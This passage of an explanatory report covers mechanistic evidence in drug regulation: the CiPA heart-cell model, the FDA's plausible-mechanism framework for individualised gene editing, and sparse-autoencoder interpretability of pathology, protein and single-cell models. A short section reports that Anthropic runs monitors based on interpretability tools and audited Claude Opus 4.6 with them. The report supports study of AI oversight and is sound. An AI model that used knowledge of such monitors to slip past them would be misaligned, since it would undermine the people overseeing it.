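The first two currents, of calcium and sodium, flow into the cell and count as negative. The other four are potassium currents that flow outwards and help the cell reset after each beat. The hERG channel carries one of these, I_Kr. If the inward currents become too large relative to the outward ones, qNet falls and the cell may fire again before it has reset, which can trigger torsade.

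Suppose the outward currents carry 100 units of charge per beat and the inward ones 60, so qNet is 40. Drug X blocks hERG, which reduces the outward charge to 80 and qNet to 20. Drug Y blocks hERG just as strongly but also reduces the inward charge to 45, so qNet is 35. A hERG test would rate the two drugs alike, although Y lowers qNet much less. In a real cell each current affects the others through the voltage, so researchers need the simulation. Like drug Y, verapamil blocks an inward current (calcium) as well as hERG, and it rarely if ever causes torsade.

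Experts sorted 28 existing drugs into three groups by their clinical record. The CiPA team used 12 to develop the model and kept 16 to test it.

| Risk of torsade | 12 training drugs | 16 held-out drugs |
|---|---|---|
| High | bepridil, dofetilide, quinidine, sotalol | azimilide, disopyramide, ibutilide, vandetanib |
| Intermediate | chlorpromazine, cisapride, ondansetron, terfenadine | astemizole, clarithromycin, clozapine, domperidone, droperidol, pimozide, risperidone |
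| Low or none | diltiazem, mexiletine, ranolazine, verapamil | loratadine, metoprolol, nifedipine, nitrendipine, tamoxifen |

### Known biology still had to pass the test

Every equation in the CiPA model represents something physiologists have measured. They had been recording currents through cell membranes since the mid-twentieth century, and Thomas O'Hara, Yoram Rudy and colleagues built the original heart-cell model in 2011 from data on healthy human hearts. ASME wrote its V&V 40 standard for this type of model. The model still needed a test to qualify, because an understood mechanism is not enough for a regulator.

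The CiPA team still tested the model, because they had adjusted the original version to reproduce the effects of drugs and had chosen qNet from several candidate measures for how well it separated the 12 training drugs. Physiology suggests that the balance of currents matters, but it does not guarantee that adding up these six currents over one beat will put drugs in the right order. So the team fixed the model, the measure and the performance criteria before testing them on the other 16 drugs. They also calculated how far variation in the laboratory measurements could shift each drug's score.

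The model met every criterion on two sets of laboratory data and did better than the alternatives, according to *Assessment of an in silico mechanistic model for proarrhythmia risk prediction* (2018). Later work on the same 28 drugs compared qNet with simpler outputs of such a simulation, with more mixed results. The fit between qNet and the drugs' risk (R²) was 0.93 for the training drugs but 0.76 for the held-out ones. For the duration of the cell's electrical pulse, the fit was 0.61 for the training drugs and 0.92 for the held-out ones. Over all 28 drugs, qNet was slightly ahead, with 0.78 against 0.74. Its large lead on the training drugs was partly due to its having been chosen on those drugs.

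Sixteen drugs is also a small sample. Even if a model classified all 16 correctly, its true error rate could be as high as 21%, by the method used for Drug A. Hardly anyone would trust a neural network with millions of weights on that evidence. The physiology makes the result more convincing because it gives an independent reason to expect the pattern seen in 28 drugs to hold for others that act on the same channels.

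A pharmacologist who knows what the model represents can also predict where its extrapolation will fail, before a patient develops torsade. Pentamidine, a drug for infections, causes torsade mainly by preventing cells from delivering new hERG channels to their surface. This effect takes hours, so a short laboratory test of channel blocking would miss it, and the simulation would start from the wrong numbers.

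### A treatment made for one patient

In the third case, evidence about mechanism has to make up for a shortage of patients. KJ Muldoon was born with CPS1 deficiency, a genetic disorder in which ammonia builds up in the blood and can damage the brain. In 2025 doctors in Philadelphia gave him a gene editor designed to correct one of his mutations. Afterwards he could eat more protein and needed less medication. No company could run a randomised trial of that product, because he may be the only person who needs it.

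FDA Commissioner Marty Makary first hinted at a "plausible mechanism" route for such treatments in April 2025. He and Vinay Prasad, who then ran the FDA's centre for biological products, later set out its principles in the *New England Journal of Medicine*, as described in Mondaq's *FDA outlines plausible mechanism approval pathway for personalized therapies*. The agency released draft guidance on 23 February 2026. The official notice, FDA's *Considerations for the Use of the Plausible Mechanism Framework* (2026), followed two days later and invited comments until 27 April. The draft mainly concerns genome editing and RNA-based therapies, where clinical evidence can come from only a few patients.

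The FDA now calls it a framework, and the law firm McDermott stresses in *FDA proposes new evidence playbook for individualized therapies* that it is not a new approval pathway. Sponsors still have to meet the legal standards for safety and effectiveness. To do so with few patients, they have to show five things:

1. A specific abnormality causes the disease.
2. The treatment targets that abnormality or a closely related process.
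3. The course of the disease in untreated patients is well known.
4. The treatment reached its target and changed it as intended.
5. Patients improved.

The first condition excludes many diseases. In the version before the draft, FDA leaders ruled out diseases defined only by a collection of symptoms or by dozens of unclear genetic associations, according to Mondaq's *FDA leadership outlines plausible mechanism pathway for bespoke therapies*. They also wanted the treatment to act directly on the cause. The list in BioSpace's *Post-Makary, new rare disease framework faces fresh uncertainty* also includes treatments that act on a well-characterised downstream or compensatory process, provided there is a clear mechanistic rationale. With each further step between the target and the disease, the theory is more likely to be wrong.

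The third condition determines how much one recovery proves. Suppose five treated patients all improve. If only 1% of untreated patients improve that much, the probability of all five doing so by chance is one in ten billion. If 30% do, it is about one in 400. For a single patient, the probabilities are 1% and 30%. Arnold & Porter's *FDA advances a plausible mechanism framework for rare disease drug development* (2026) explains that the FDA must be able to attribute the improvement to the treatment and not to a natural change in the disease. The agency recommends observing patients for a period before treatment, so that each patient's condition can be compared before and after.

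For the fourth condition, sponsors may use clinical or laboratory data to confirm that the treatment hit its target. Direct proof can be hard to get. Taking a sample of KJ's liver was too risky, so his doctors had to infer the editing from his improvement. In such cases, the fourth and fifth conditions rest on the same observation, so the evidence is weaker than it would be if all five conditions were met independently.

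Mechanism also supports extrapolation from one version of a gene-editing treatment to another. One disease can result from many different mutations in the same gene, each of which needs a slightly different editor. According to the draft quoted in Becaris Publishing's *FDA proposes plausible mechanism framework*, a "highly supported plausible mechanism of action" may justify adding versions that no patient has tried, for some editing products. On 27 October 2026 the FDA issued a second draft, *Individualized Human Genome Editing Products*, on applications for such products and their management after approval. According to RAPS's *FDA issues draft guidance on individualized gene editing products*, companies could develop several versions under a single application for permission to test them in people.

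This extrapolation is more convincing for benefit than for safety. If two editors repair the same gene in the same cells, the second will probably help for the same reason as the first. But an editor uses a short guide sequence to find its target in the genome, and a new guide may match different unintended sites. Those sites can't be predicted from the shared mechanism, so each version needs its own search for them.

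### Objections to the framework, and the FDA's answer

Most of the criticism concerns the third condition, a "well-characterized natural history". Patient groups called it vague and feared that it would exclude many rare diseases, according to Pink Sheet's *US FDA's Plausible Mechanism Framework May Exclude Patients It Aims To Help*. Patients with the rarest diseases most need the framework, and the usual course of those diseases is the least known. Sponsors could partly solve this by pooling records of patients with different mutations in the same gene, but some mutations cause much milder disease than others.

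The International Society for Pharmacoepidemiology (ISPE, 2026), which shares its initials with the engineers' society that commented on Annex 22, wanted the comparison data to be contemporary. Old records can make a useless treatment look effective, and so can outdated predictions in a trial without a control group. The society also suggested using high-quality data from other countries, which would help with the shortage of patients.

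Craven (2026) reported in *Former officials propose changes to FDA's plausible mechanism pathway* that two former FDA officials proposed further changes in March 2026. The framework can hardly work without external controls, meaning comparisons with patients outside the trial. After Makary left, BioSpace questioned whether the agency would remain as open to them.

Teresa Buracchio, who directs the FDA's neuroscience office, has responded to the suspicion that "plausible" is too low a standard by saying that the mechanisms of these very specific treatments are "very plausible, or maybe even probable". That is fair for a gene editor aimed at a known mutation, but it does not answer the objections about natural history. Buracchio was also one of the two officials who recommended approving trofinetide despite its unclear mechanism. The two positions are consistent, because trofinetide had a randomised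 trial, whereas nobody can run one for an individualised treatment, so regulators have to rely partly on the mechanism instead.

The FDA's revised draft guidance on substantial evidence of effectiveness would also accept a single pivotal trial in more circumstances, if other evidence confirms it. That evidence can include mechanistic and biological information, according to Arnold & Porter's *FDA issues revised draft guidance on demonstrating substantial evidence of effectiveness* (2026).

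### When a mechanism deserves weight

| | What mechanism does | How scientists established it | What still needs testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Impurities (M7) | Supplies the rules for one model and guides expert review | Chemical experiments and thousands of bacterial tests | Predictions on independent chemicals; a negative Ames test overrules an alert |
| Heart rhythm (CiPA) | Supports extrapolation from 28 drugs to new ones | Measurements of channels and human heart cells | The frozen model, on 16 held-out drugs |
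| Individualised treatments | Partly replaces a large trial, and supports extrapolation to new versions | Genetic studies of the disease and laboratory work on the treatment | Whether the treatment hit its target, and whether patients improved |

In each case, scientists had largely established the mechanism before anyone used it to defend a particular prediction or product. A reviewer who doubts a structural alert can look up the chemistry, and one who doubts the CiPA equations can repeat the measurements. A SHAP chart, by contrast, comes from the model under review, so it can't serve as independent evidence for that model.

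Independent support for a theory is not enough, though, if the theory doesn't extend to the outcome that matters. In the 1980s many doctors gave heart-attack survivors drugs to suppress extra heartbeats, because patients with more of these beats were more likely to die suddenly. The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial enrolled only people whose extra beats the drugs had been shown to suppress. By the final report on two of the drugs, encainide and flecainide, 63 of 755 treated patients had died, compared with 26 of 743 on placebo. Suppressing the beats was the wrong target. A sponsor using the plausible mechanism framework could also choose the wrong target if it aimed at a downstream process, so proof that a treatment hit its target cannot replace the fifth condition.

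The theory also has to cover the new case. It does when an impurity shares an alerting group with a tested drug, but not when pentamidine affects hERG in a way the laboratory test doesn't measure. Support for the theory should also be stronger when a mistake would be harder to catch later. A company that doubts a prediction about an impurity can run an Ames test, but a gene edit is usually permanent.

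The model for Drug A could meet some of these conditions. An analysis showing that its score depends mainly on kidney function would deserve weight if separate experiments had established that the kidneys clear the drug and that high blood levels cause the reaction. The sponsor could then defend using the model in a hospital whose patients differ in other ways. The sponsor would still have to show that the analysis describes the model correctly, which is much less of a problem for CiPA because its developers wrote the equations themselves.

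## What mechanistic interpretability finds inside biomedical models

Physiologists wrote the equations for the CiPA heart cell by hand, but a neural network learns what to compute during training, so anyone who wants to know what it computes has to work that out from the trained network. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability have tried this on models of tissue images, proteins and single cells, mostly with sparse autoencoders, and have found features that correspond to real biology. But sparse autoencoders have done badly in several tests, which limits what a drug company could prove with them.

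### From internal activity to a labelled feature

A network processes its input in layers, and each layer passes a list of numbers, called its activity, to the next. Researchers run many thousands of inputs through the network and record one layer's activity for each one.

Individual numbers in the list are often hard to interpret because the same number might be high for scar tissue, folded slides and a certain shade of pink. The usual explanation is *superposition*, in which the network represents more features than it has numbers, so each feature is a direction, meaning a particular combination of many numbers. The directions overlap, but this causes little confusion if only a few features are active at once.

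The researchers then train a second network, the sparse autoencoder, to rewrite each recorded list *x* as a sum of a few features:

x ≈ x̂ = b + z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + … + zₘdₘ

Here *dⱼ* is the direction of feature *j*, *zⱼ* is how strongly the feature is active, and *b* is a constant. The number of features, *m*, is usually many times the length of *x*, but most of the *z* values are zero for any one input. A common version of the training minimises

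L = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ |zⱼ|

averaged over the recorded lists. The first term is the reconstruction error and the second is a penalty for using features, with λ setting the balance. Another version, TopK, has no penalty and simply keeps the *k* most active features.

Suppose the list has only two numbers, (3, 4), and three directions are available: (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). The autoencoder can rebuild the list exactly from the first two directions, with activities of 3 and 4, or from the third alone, with an activity of 5. The penalty is 7λ for the pair and 5λ for the single direction, so training favours the single direction. Both descriptions fit the recorded activity equally well, so the choice between them depends on the researchers' preference for short descriptions.

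Researchers label a feature by looking at the inputs that activate it most, comparing them with expert annotations, or having a language model write a description. Such a label is correlational evidence, which shows that the network contains some information but not that it uses it. For example, the blood-pressure model could have a feature that tracks kidney function even if its score depends on something else.

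To get causal evidence, the researchers change *zⱼ*, put the altered list back into the network and run the remaining layers. If setting the kidney feature to zero lowers the risk score, and zeroing random features of similar strength hardly changes it, the score depends on the kidney feature.

### Plasma cells in a pathology model

PathAI, which makes AIM-NASH, has tried the method on another of its models, PLUTO. PLUTO is a foundation model, a general-purpose network that turns a small piece of a tissue image into a list of numbers. Developers can build many tools on it, such as ones that count cells or grade tumours. In *Interpretability analysis on a pathology foundation model reveals biologically relevant embeddings*, Le, Shen and colleagues (2024) analysed a small version of PLUTO on two datasets, one of pathology images and one that paired such images with measurements of gene activity.

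Some features rose and fell with the number of cells of one type. One feature's activity had a correlation of 0.7 with the number of plasma cells, the immune cells that make antibodies. That is a strong link for a network that learned from images alone, but it accounts for only about half of the variation (0.7² = 0.49). Errors in the cell counts might explain part of the rest. The feature might also respond to something that often accompanies plasma cells, such as inflamed tissue.

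As a control, the researchers applied the same sparse autoencoder procedure to a network trained on ordinary photographs and found no features for cell types such as plasma cells. The cell-type features in PLUTO therefore come from what it learned about tissue.

A later version of the work, *Evaluating the Utility of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpreting a Pathology Foundation Model*, also found the features in a dataset from outside the original domain. PLUTO's deeper layers became robust to non-biological factors such as scanner type, but the features still did not separate completely into single concepts.

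The finding about scanners would interest a regulator most, but it has the least evidence behind it. Le and colleagues checked only five cell-type features per layer. Even if those five stay steady across scanners, another feature may track the scanner, and a tool built on PLUTO could use it. In 2025, Gianluca Carloni and colleagues compared pathology foundation models on slides from several scanners and found that the choice of scanner still affected the results.

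Le and colleagues did not alter any features, so all their evidence is correlational. A sponsor could cite it to show that PLUTO contains information about plasma cells. The sponsor would have to alter the feature in its own tool to show that the tool's tumour score depends on that information.

### A protein model with its weights shuffled

Drug researchers study and design proteins with protein language models, which learn by predicting hidden amino acids in natural protein sequences. *InterPLM* (Simon and Zou, 2024) examined a small one, ESM-2-8M, which has six layers with 320 numbers each. It used sparse autoencoders to rewrite each layer in terms of about 10,000 features.

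Biologists have already annotated many proteins in a public database, Swiss-Prot, which gave Simon and Zou something to compare the features with. They took 433 concepts, such as types of binding site, and scored how well each feature matched each concept:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Precision is the share of the feature's activity that falls inside the annotated region, and recall is the share of the region that the feature covers. One feature was active at two positions in a family of enzymes called tyrosine recombinases. Its precision was perfect, but the annotated region is hundreds of amino acids long, so the feature's recall was 0.011 and its F1 about 0.02. Simon and Zou therefore counted recall by region instead of by amino acid. The feature was active in every region tested, so its F1 rose to 1. This correction is sensible, but it also makes a match easier.

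Simon and Zou counted a feature as a match if its F1 was above 0.5 both on the proteins used to select it and on a held-out set. They applied the same rule to the model's original neurons and to a copy of the model with shuffled weights.

| | Original neurons | Autoencoder features | Features of the shuffled model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matches in the best layer | 46 | 2,548 | 0 |
| Concepts matched | 15 | 143 | 0 |

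Features have 55 times as many concept matches as neurons, but the autoencoder also has about 32 times as many features as there are neurons, so the difference in match rates is much smaller. In the best layer, some 14% of neurons match a concept, compared with roughly a quarter of features. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) go further in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, arguing that neurons in language models are "sparse, concisely describable, and predictable". They studied units inside the layers, whereas Simon and Zou studied the lists of numbers passed between layers, so both results could be right.

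The shuffled model had no features for binding sites or other Swiss-Prot concepts, so the trained model's features for them depend on what it learned. But the shuffled model did have hundreds of features for individual amino acids. A feature that detects glycine is therefore not evidence of learning, because glycine is already in the input.

A label can also be imprecise even when the feature matches a concept. Three features received the same label, for the barrel-shaped part of a bacterial receptor. One matched it almost perfectly, with an F1 of 0.998. The other two, with F1 scores of 0.793 and 0.611, also responded to barrels in other proteins, so someone who read only the labels would mistake the three features for duplicates. Across the layers, fewer than 20% of features matched any Swiss-Prot concept, and Simon and Zou used a language model to describe many of the others.

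They also altered some features, and ESM-2's predictions changed in ways that fitted the features' labels, even for amino acids they had not altered. This is causal evidence about the model, but only laboratory tests can show whether a protein designed this way would work.

### Cell models that know which genes go together

Geneformer and scGPT are foundation models of gene activity in single cells. Researchers hope to use such models to predict how a cell will respond when a drug blocks a gene, which would help them choose drug targets. To do this, a model has to represent which genes control which others, not just which genes tend to be active at the same time.

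Kendiukhov (2026), in *Causal Circuit Tracing Reveals Distinct Computational Architectures in Single-Cell Foundation Models*, removed features one at a time and measured how features in later layers responded. About 80,000 runs produced 96,892 links between features. The effects were large, averaging 1.05 standard deviations in Geneformer and 1.40 in scGPT. Kendiukhov rated about 53% of the links as biologically coherent. The two models shared 1,142 linked pairs of biological domains, 10.6 times as many as expected by chance.

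Kendiukhov then compared the links with experiments in which biologists had used CRISPRi to reduce the activity of individual genes in cells. The models' links had the right direction 56.4% of the time, compared with 50% expected by chance. Kendiukhov concluded that the models had learned which genes are active together, but not which ones cause changes in others. A company that chose 100 drug targets by these links could expect to have the direction wrong for about 44 of them.

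The companion paper, *Sparse autoencoders reveal organized biological knowledge but minimal regulatory logic* (2026), catalogues 82,525 features in Geneformer and 24,527 in scGPT. Between 29% and 59% of them match known biology. But when an experimenter switches off a gene that regulates others, the features mostly respond to the overall change in the cell's state, and few correspond to the regulated genes. A control experiment with cells from several tissues suggested that the models themselves are the limiting factor.

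*From Observation to Insight* (2026) concludes that research of this kind interprets "the *model*, not the *world*". It also reviews evidence that such models do not yet beat simpler methods at predicting the effects of switching genes on or off. I think Kendiukhov's negative result is more useful to a regulator than the long catalogue of features, because it gives a reason not to use these models for a particular purpose. But that reason came from the comparison with real cells, which a reviewer could have requested without knowing anything about the features.

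### How much does the account leave out?

A sparse autoencoder only approximates the network's activity. Researchers usually report how good the approximation is as explained variance:

1 − (average of ‖x − x̂‖²) / (average of ‖x − x̄‖²)

where *x̄* is the average list. For one layer of the language model Gemma 2 2B, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, obtained 0.85, so the features leave out 15% of the variance. Le and colleagues give no comparable figure for PLUTO in their text.

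The missing 15% may matter more than its size suggests. Bushnaq (2024), in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*, estimated that replacing one layer's activity in a language model with the autoencoder's version typically makes the model as bad at predicting text as one trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the computing power. Leo Gao, who has worked on large sparse autoencoders, basically agreed. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind also found the estimate plausible, but cautioned that it is difficult to convert a loss of quality into computing power. Autoencoders have changed since then, so the exact figures may be out of date.

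A sponsor could measure the loss in clinical terms. The Drug A model caught 39 of 40 reactions. Suppose it catches only 33 when its activations are replaced with the autoencoder's reconstruction. Six more people who have reactions would then be sent home, because the features omit information the model needs to identify them. An explanation made of those features would be unsafe to rely on, however much variance they explain.

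### The same data, a different set of features

Training an autoencoder starts from random numbers, and a different start can lead to different features. Paulo and Belrose (2025, *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*) trained autoencoders with 131,000 features on one layer of Llama 3 8B, varying just the random start. Only 30% of the features recurred from run to run. Autoencoders with a penalty in their loss were more stable than TopK autoencoders. Paulo and Belrose advise treating the features as a useful way to divide up the network's activity, not as a list of what the network truly uses.

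That could be a serious problem for a drug application. If the sponsor's analysis finds a kidney feature and the regulator's own run does not, neither the sponsor nor the regulator can tell which analysis describes the model better.

Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) offer a partial answer in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*. They estimated how likely each feature is to reappear in another run, and found that the stable features carry most of the information that matters for reconstruction and prediction. The unstable ones have little effect individually and mostly respond to rare, superficial patterns. Groups of unstable features from different runs can also capture the same variation, even when the individual features differ. For example, two features from one run might represent a slide's colour as amounts of pink and purple, while two from another represent it as overall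 darkness and the balance of pink to purple.

A sponsor could therefore repeat the training ten times and rely only on features, or groups of features, that recur. This would cost little compared with a trial, but it would not help with an important but rare feature, such as one for a medicine that only a few participants take.

Korznikov and colleagues showed how easily autoencoders miss rare features. They built artificial activity from 3,200 known features, about 20 active at a time, and checked how many an autoencoder could recover. When some features were much rarer than others, as in real networks, all four designs explained about 71% of the variance, but three recovered only 7–9% of the true features, nearly all of them common. The fourth, TopK, recovered 43%. When every feature was equally common, TopK found 99.9%, while another leading design found 3 of the 3,200.

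A decomposition can fit the activity fairly well and still be almost entirely wrong. TopK succeeded in the easy case, so this failure is not inevitable, but on a real network nobody has a list of the true features to check the decomposition against.

### Features in networks that have learned nothing

Adebayo and colleagues tested saliency maps on networks with random weights. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (Heap, Lawson and colleagues, 2025) applied the same test to sparse autoencoders, using trained and randomly weighted language models of 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. A language model described each feature and was scored on how well it could use the description to identify where in a text the feature was active. For the largest model, the scores for the trained and random networks overlapped. When the researchers fed a trained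 network random input as a check, the scores fell almost to chance.

Random networks may get good scores because language is already sparse. A word like "serendipitous" is rare, and a random network can preserve that pattern without computing anything useful from it. The glycine features in the shuffled protein model probably arise the same way.

But features in random networks tended to respond to single words or word fragments at every depth, while those in trained networks responded to more varied words in later layers, as one would expect of more abstract concepts. Heap and colleagues accept that some features reflect learned computation, but they object to using an average score as proof of it.

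Korznikov and colleagues ran a related test on a trained network, keeping parts of the autoencoder at or near random values. These autoencoders did almost as well as fully trained ones.

| Measure | Partly random | Fully trained |
|---|---|---|
| Explained variance | 0.79 | 0.85 |
| Interpretability of features | 0.87 | 0.90 |
| Finding a given concept with few features | 0.69 | 0.72 |
| Changing one fact without disturbing others | 0.73 | 0.72 |

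The last row is the most worrying because it concerns causal evidence. Researchers could make targeted changes to the model almost as well using features that had barely learned anything. One of the three random designs was not very random, since it let each direction turn up to 37° from its starting point, which leaves considerable room for learning. Still, a sponsor that reported only the right-hand column would have shown a regulator very little.

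InterPLM does better here than most such studies because its shuffled control scored zero on the concepts that matter. It differs because Simon and Zou compared features with biologists' independent annotations, whereas a language model can accurately describe a trivial feature.

### Two explanations that fit every case so far

Even if the features are right, more than one account of how they combine may fit the model's behaviour. In 2025 Maxime Méloux and colleagues studied networks so small that they could list every candidate explanation. They found that several circuits (parts of a network that perform a task) could reproduce the same behaviour, and that a single circuit could have several interpretations. They suggested that an explanation may not need to be unique if it helps people predict and control the network.

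Rival explanations of a model matter to a regulator if they predict different things for future patients. Suppose one analysis finds that a blood-pressure model gives high scores for poor kidney function, and another finds that it gives high scores for the reduced doses doctors prescribe to people with poor kidney function. Both analyses fit the existing data because the two almost always occur together. But they predict different scores for a patient with poor kidney function who is taking a full dose. The sponsor can run the model on such patients to see which explanation fails. It can also check whether the model's scores for them are right, which matters more.

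### Narrower tools at the AI companies

The AI companies with the most experience of these methods have lowered their aims. In *Interpretability team priorities update* (3 December 2026), Lindsey announced that Anthropic's interpretability team had moved away from its long-term goal of fully explaining neural networks to concentrate on safety work that could be useful immediately or within 6 to 18 months. A complete account of a model's mechanisms has proved difficult, but tools that translate internal activity into text are proving workable. Anthropic already runs monitors based on these tools, though the team does not consider them reliable enough to be the main safeguard. Google DeepMind's team had described a similar change a year earlier in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels et al., 2025).

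One of these tools is made by training two copies of the model under study. One copy learns to describe the model's activity in words, and the other learns to rebuild that activity from the description alone. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, used the tool in an audit of Claude Opus 4.6. Training rewards accurate reconstruction but does not directly reward truthful description, so they confirmed their findings by other methods.

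Many biomedical models are much smaller than Claude. ESM-2-8M has only about eight million parameters, so a fuller explanation of how it works may be possible. But if a regulator required a complete explanation before approving large models in general, few sponsors could currently provide one.

### What a sponsor could put in a credibility plan

A feature analysis could contribute to the FDA's credibility plan in four ways. In each, other evidence has to confirm what the analysis suggests.

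| Purpose | What a feature analysis might find | What has to confirm it |
|---|---|---|
| Finding shortcuts | The score changes with a feature that tracks something irrelevant, such as the scanner | A test on cases where the shortcut gives the wrong answer |
| Limiting the context of use | The model lacks information that a proposed use requires | Poor results on data from that use, such as the CRISPRi experiments |
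| Choosing tests | Two explanations that disagree about a type of patient | The model's results for patients of that type |
| Monitoring | A feature becomes more active than it was during testing | Expert readings of a sample of recent cases |

Setting limits on a model's use does not always require a full explanation of how it works. Simon and Zou cite evidence that protein models mainly store patterns that evolution has preserved, rather than learning the physics of proteins. A sponsor using such a model on a designed protein with no natural relatives should therefore expect worse predictions, and could test a few of these proteins before relying on the model.

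### A feature that tracks the scanner

Suppose a sponsor uses a neural network to find patients with advanced liver scarring for a trial, and the hospitals use two scanners, A and B. The developers train a sparse autoencoder on their development slides. They find a feature that is active on 94% of slides from scanner B and 3% from scanner A.

This correlation may be harmless, because the two scanners reproduce colours slightly differently and a network can encode that difference without using it. To test this, the developers take 100 development slides from scanner B that show advanced scarring. The network misses 30 of them. When the developers set the feature to zero, the network detects 20 of those 30. Setting random features of similar strength to zero recovers two on average. The network apparently scores slides lower when they come from scanner B, possibly because the hospital with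 that scanner had contributed mostly mild cases, according to the development records.

The sponsor had planned to test the model on 1,000 new slides, 300 of them with advanced scarring, and had agreed with the regulator that the model should find at least 85% of those 300. Before opening the test data, the sponsor now adds a second condition, that the model must find at least 85% of the advanced scarring slides from each scanner.

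| Scanner | Slides with advanced scarring | Found by the model | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 240 | 228 | 95% |
| B | 60 | 42 | 70% |
| Both | 300 | 270 | 90% |

Under the original plan, the model would have passed with 90%, but on scanner B it clearly fails because the 95% interval is about 57% to 81%.

However, the patients from scanner B's hospital might be harder to diagnose. To check, the sponsor puts the same 60 glass slides through scanner A. The model now finds 57 of them, including all 42 that it found before. It missed the other 15 patients with scanner B but found them with scanner A. If the scanner made no difference, the probability that all 15 would differ in the same direction would be 2 × 0.5¹⁵, or about one in 16,000.

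The sponsor can now restrict the model to scanner A, or retrain it on slides scanned both ways and collect a new test set. If the sponsor restricts the model, it can keep monitoring the feature. A sudden rise in the feature on slides from scanner A, perhaps after a software update, would be a reason to have pathologists check recent cases.

The sponsor could have done all of this without a sparse autoencoder. Pathologists know that scanners differ, and the EMA limited AIM-NASH to one scanner without any feature analysis. Splitting the results by every recorded factor takes little effort and should come first. A feature analysis adds more when nobody recorded the relevant factor, such as the batch of stain or the thickness of the tissue section. *EXPOSE* (2026) applies sparse autoencoders to the wider problem of making pathology models robust to changes in the source of their images.

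The developers also have to look for suspicious features in development data only, so that the final test slides stay independent.

### Who checks the autoencoder?

An interpretability tool is itself a model, so a reviewer could apply the FDA's questions to it. The answers depend on its context of use. If the developers use it only to suggest extra tests, its influence is low, and a false alarm wastes some slides and a few days. But if they find no scanner feature and propose to skip the test on scanner B, the tool's influence is high, because nothing else would catch the error. No regulator should accept that proposal today, because three of four designs recovered fewer than a tenth of the known features in a realistic simulation.

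To validate the tool for finding shortcuts, researchers would have to measure how often it finds them. They could train 40 networks with a planted shortcut and 40 without, and give all 80 to analysts who don't know which are which. If the analysts find 34 of the 40 shortcuts, the detection rate is 85%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 70% to 94%, so the tool might miss as many as three in ten. The 40 clean networks would give the rate of false alarms. The planted shortcuts should include subtle ones, since Adebayo and colleagues found those the hardest to detect with feature attributions.

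Experts need to check the labels separately. In the study that introduced *Histoscope*, an open-source tool for inspecting the features of pathology models, two pathologists who did not know the tool's ratings reviewed features of a model applied to colorectal tissue. They judged that 82% of the features represented a single concept, and they confirmed all 50 that the tool had rated as doing so. A regulator could assess this kind of result, although confirming 50 out of 50 is still compatible with an error rate of up to 7%. The result concerns only the labels and does not show that a diagnosis depends on the features.

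A sponsor would also have to report how the clinical model performs when it runs on the autoencoder's reconstruction, how many runs reproduce the feature, and whether the feature appears in a copy of the model with random weights. It would need a record of the autoencoder's version and training data too, because an autoencoder trained only on slides from scanner A might have no feature for scanner B.

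Neither the FDA nor the EMA asks for an analysis of this kind in the guidance discussed so far, and the EMA's assessors did not ask for one in their questions about AIM-NASH and PROCOVA. A company may have submitted one without the public knowing, since most of what sponsors send to regulators is confidential. If so, its reviewers had no published standard for judging the autoencoder, though they could have judged a test split by scanner in the usual way.

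## The FDA's 2026 proposal for generative AI without one fixed use

A sponsor can split the liver model's results by scanner because the model does one task and its slides vary in a limited number of ways. But patients may ask a language model about almost anything, such as a rash, a dose of insulin or a pain they have trouble describing, and it may word its answer differently each time. The FDA judges a model's credibility for one context of use, and nobody could write a separate context of use, with its own test, for each of the thousands of things such a model can do.

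At a public meeting in November 2024, FDA scientist Aldo Badano said that one difficulty with generative AI is defining a product's intended use, because both the inputs and the outputs are open-ended, according to RAPS. In August 2026, the agency's device centre suggested addressing this by assessing the software much as doctors are assessed.

### A discussion paper about devices

The suggestion appears in the FDA's *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, a discussion paper with 26 questions for the public. The paper covers medical devices, which include some software for diagnosis and treatment, but not AI evidence in an application to sell a drug. A drug company using a language model for such evidence still has to justify each use under the seven-step draft. The draft EU rule for factories would bar language models from critical manufacturing.

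The FDA stresses that the paper is neither guidance nor a change of policy, and leaves open whether it would need new legal powers. Some legal experts question its authority over devices that can do a doctor's work, according to Law360's *FDA 'Competency' Take On AI Regs Sparks Legal Concerns*. Formal rules may be years away. The agency published its first discussion paper on AI devices in 2019 and the main guidance only years later, according to the law firm Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026).

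Others had compared generative AI with doctors before the agency did. In March 2026, Bakul Patel of Google and David Blumenthal of Harvard argued that oversight of generative AI in clinics should resemble the training and certification of clinicians (Craven, 2026, *Experts propose new framework for overseeing genAI health tools*). Google would benefit from a workable route to market.

Regulators have little experience with generative AI devices. A government spokesperson told MedTech Dive that the FDA had authorised more than 1,500 devices with an AI component but none that use generative AI. Innolitics, a consultancy that helps companies bring AI devices to market, counts one exception, UpDoc, which follows up with patients between visits. The FDA cleared it in December 2025 for a narrow function supervised by clinicians. The two sources may define generative AI devices differently, because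 UpDoc uses a language model to converse with patients but a fixed protocol governs what it does.

### Grading the risk, then the competence

The FDA would first place each function of a device on a grid. One axis measures how independently the software acts, whether it offers information, directs the user to do something, or acts alone. The other measures the harm if someone relies on a wrong output. Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026) gives some of the agency's examples. Advice on hydrocortisone for poison ivy and advice on whether chest pain needs emergency care both only offer information, but the first is low on the grid and the second is high. Adding "talk to your doctor" would not lower the rating.

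Covington compares the grid to the matrix of model influence and decision consequence in the FDA's draft guidance on drugs. It also notes that the agency has not said how much evidence each part of the grid would require.

The company would then test the finished device, with its instructions and safeguards in place, and not merely the language model underneath. The FDA lists ten competencies, from which it would select according to the device's use and risk:

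- On safety, the device has to recognise emergencies, stay within its scope and show uncertainty where it should.
- Clinical proficiency covers medical knowledge, gathering information, calculation (of doses, for example) and communication.
- Generalisability means that answers hold up across repeated runs and rewordings, and across groups of patients.
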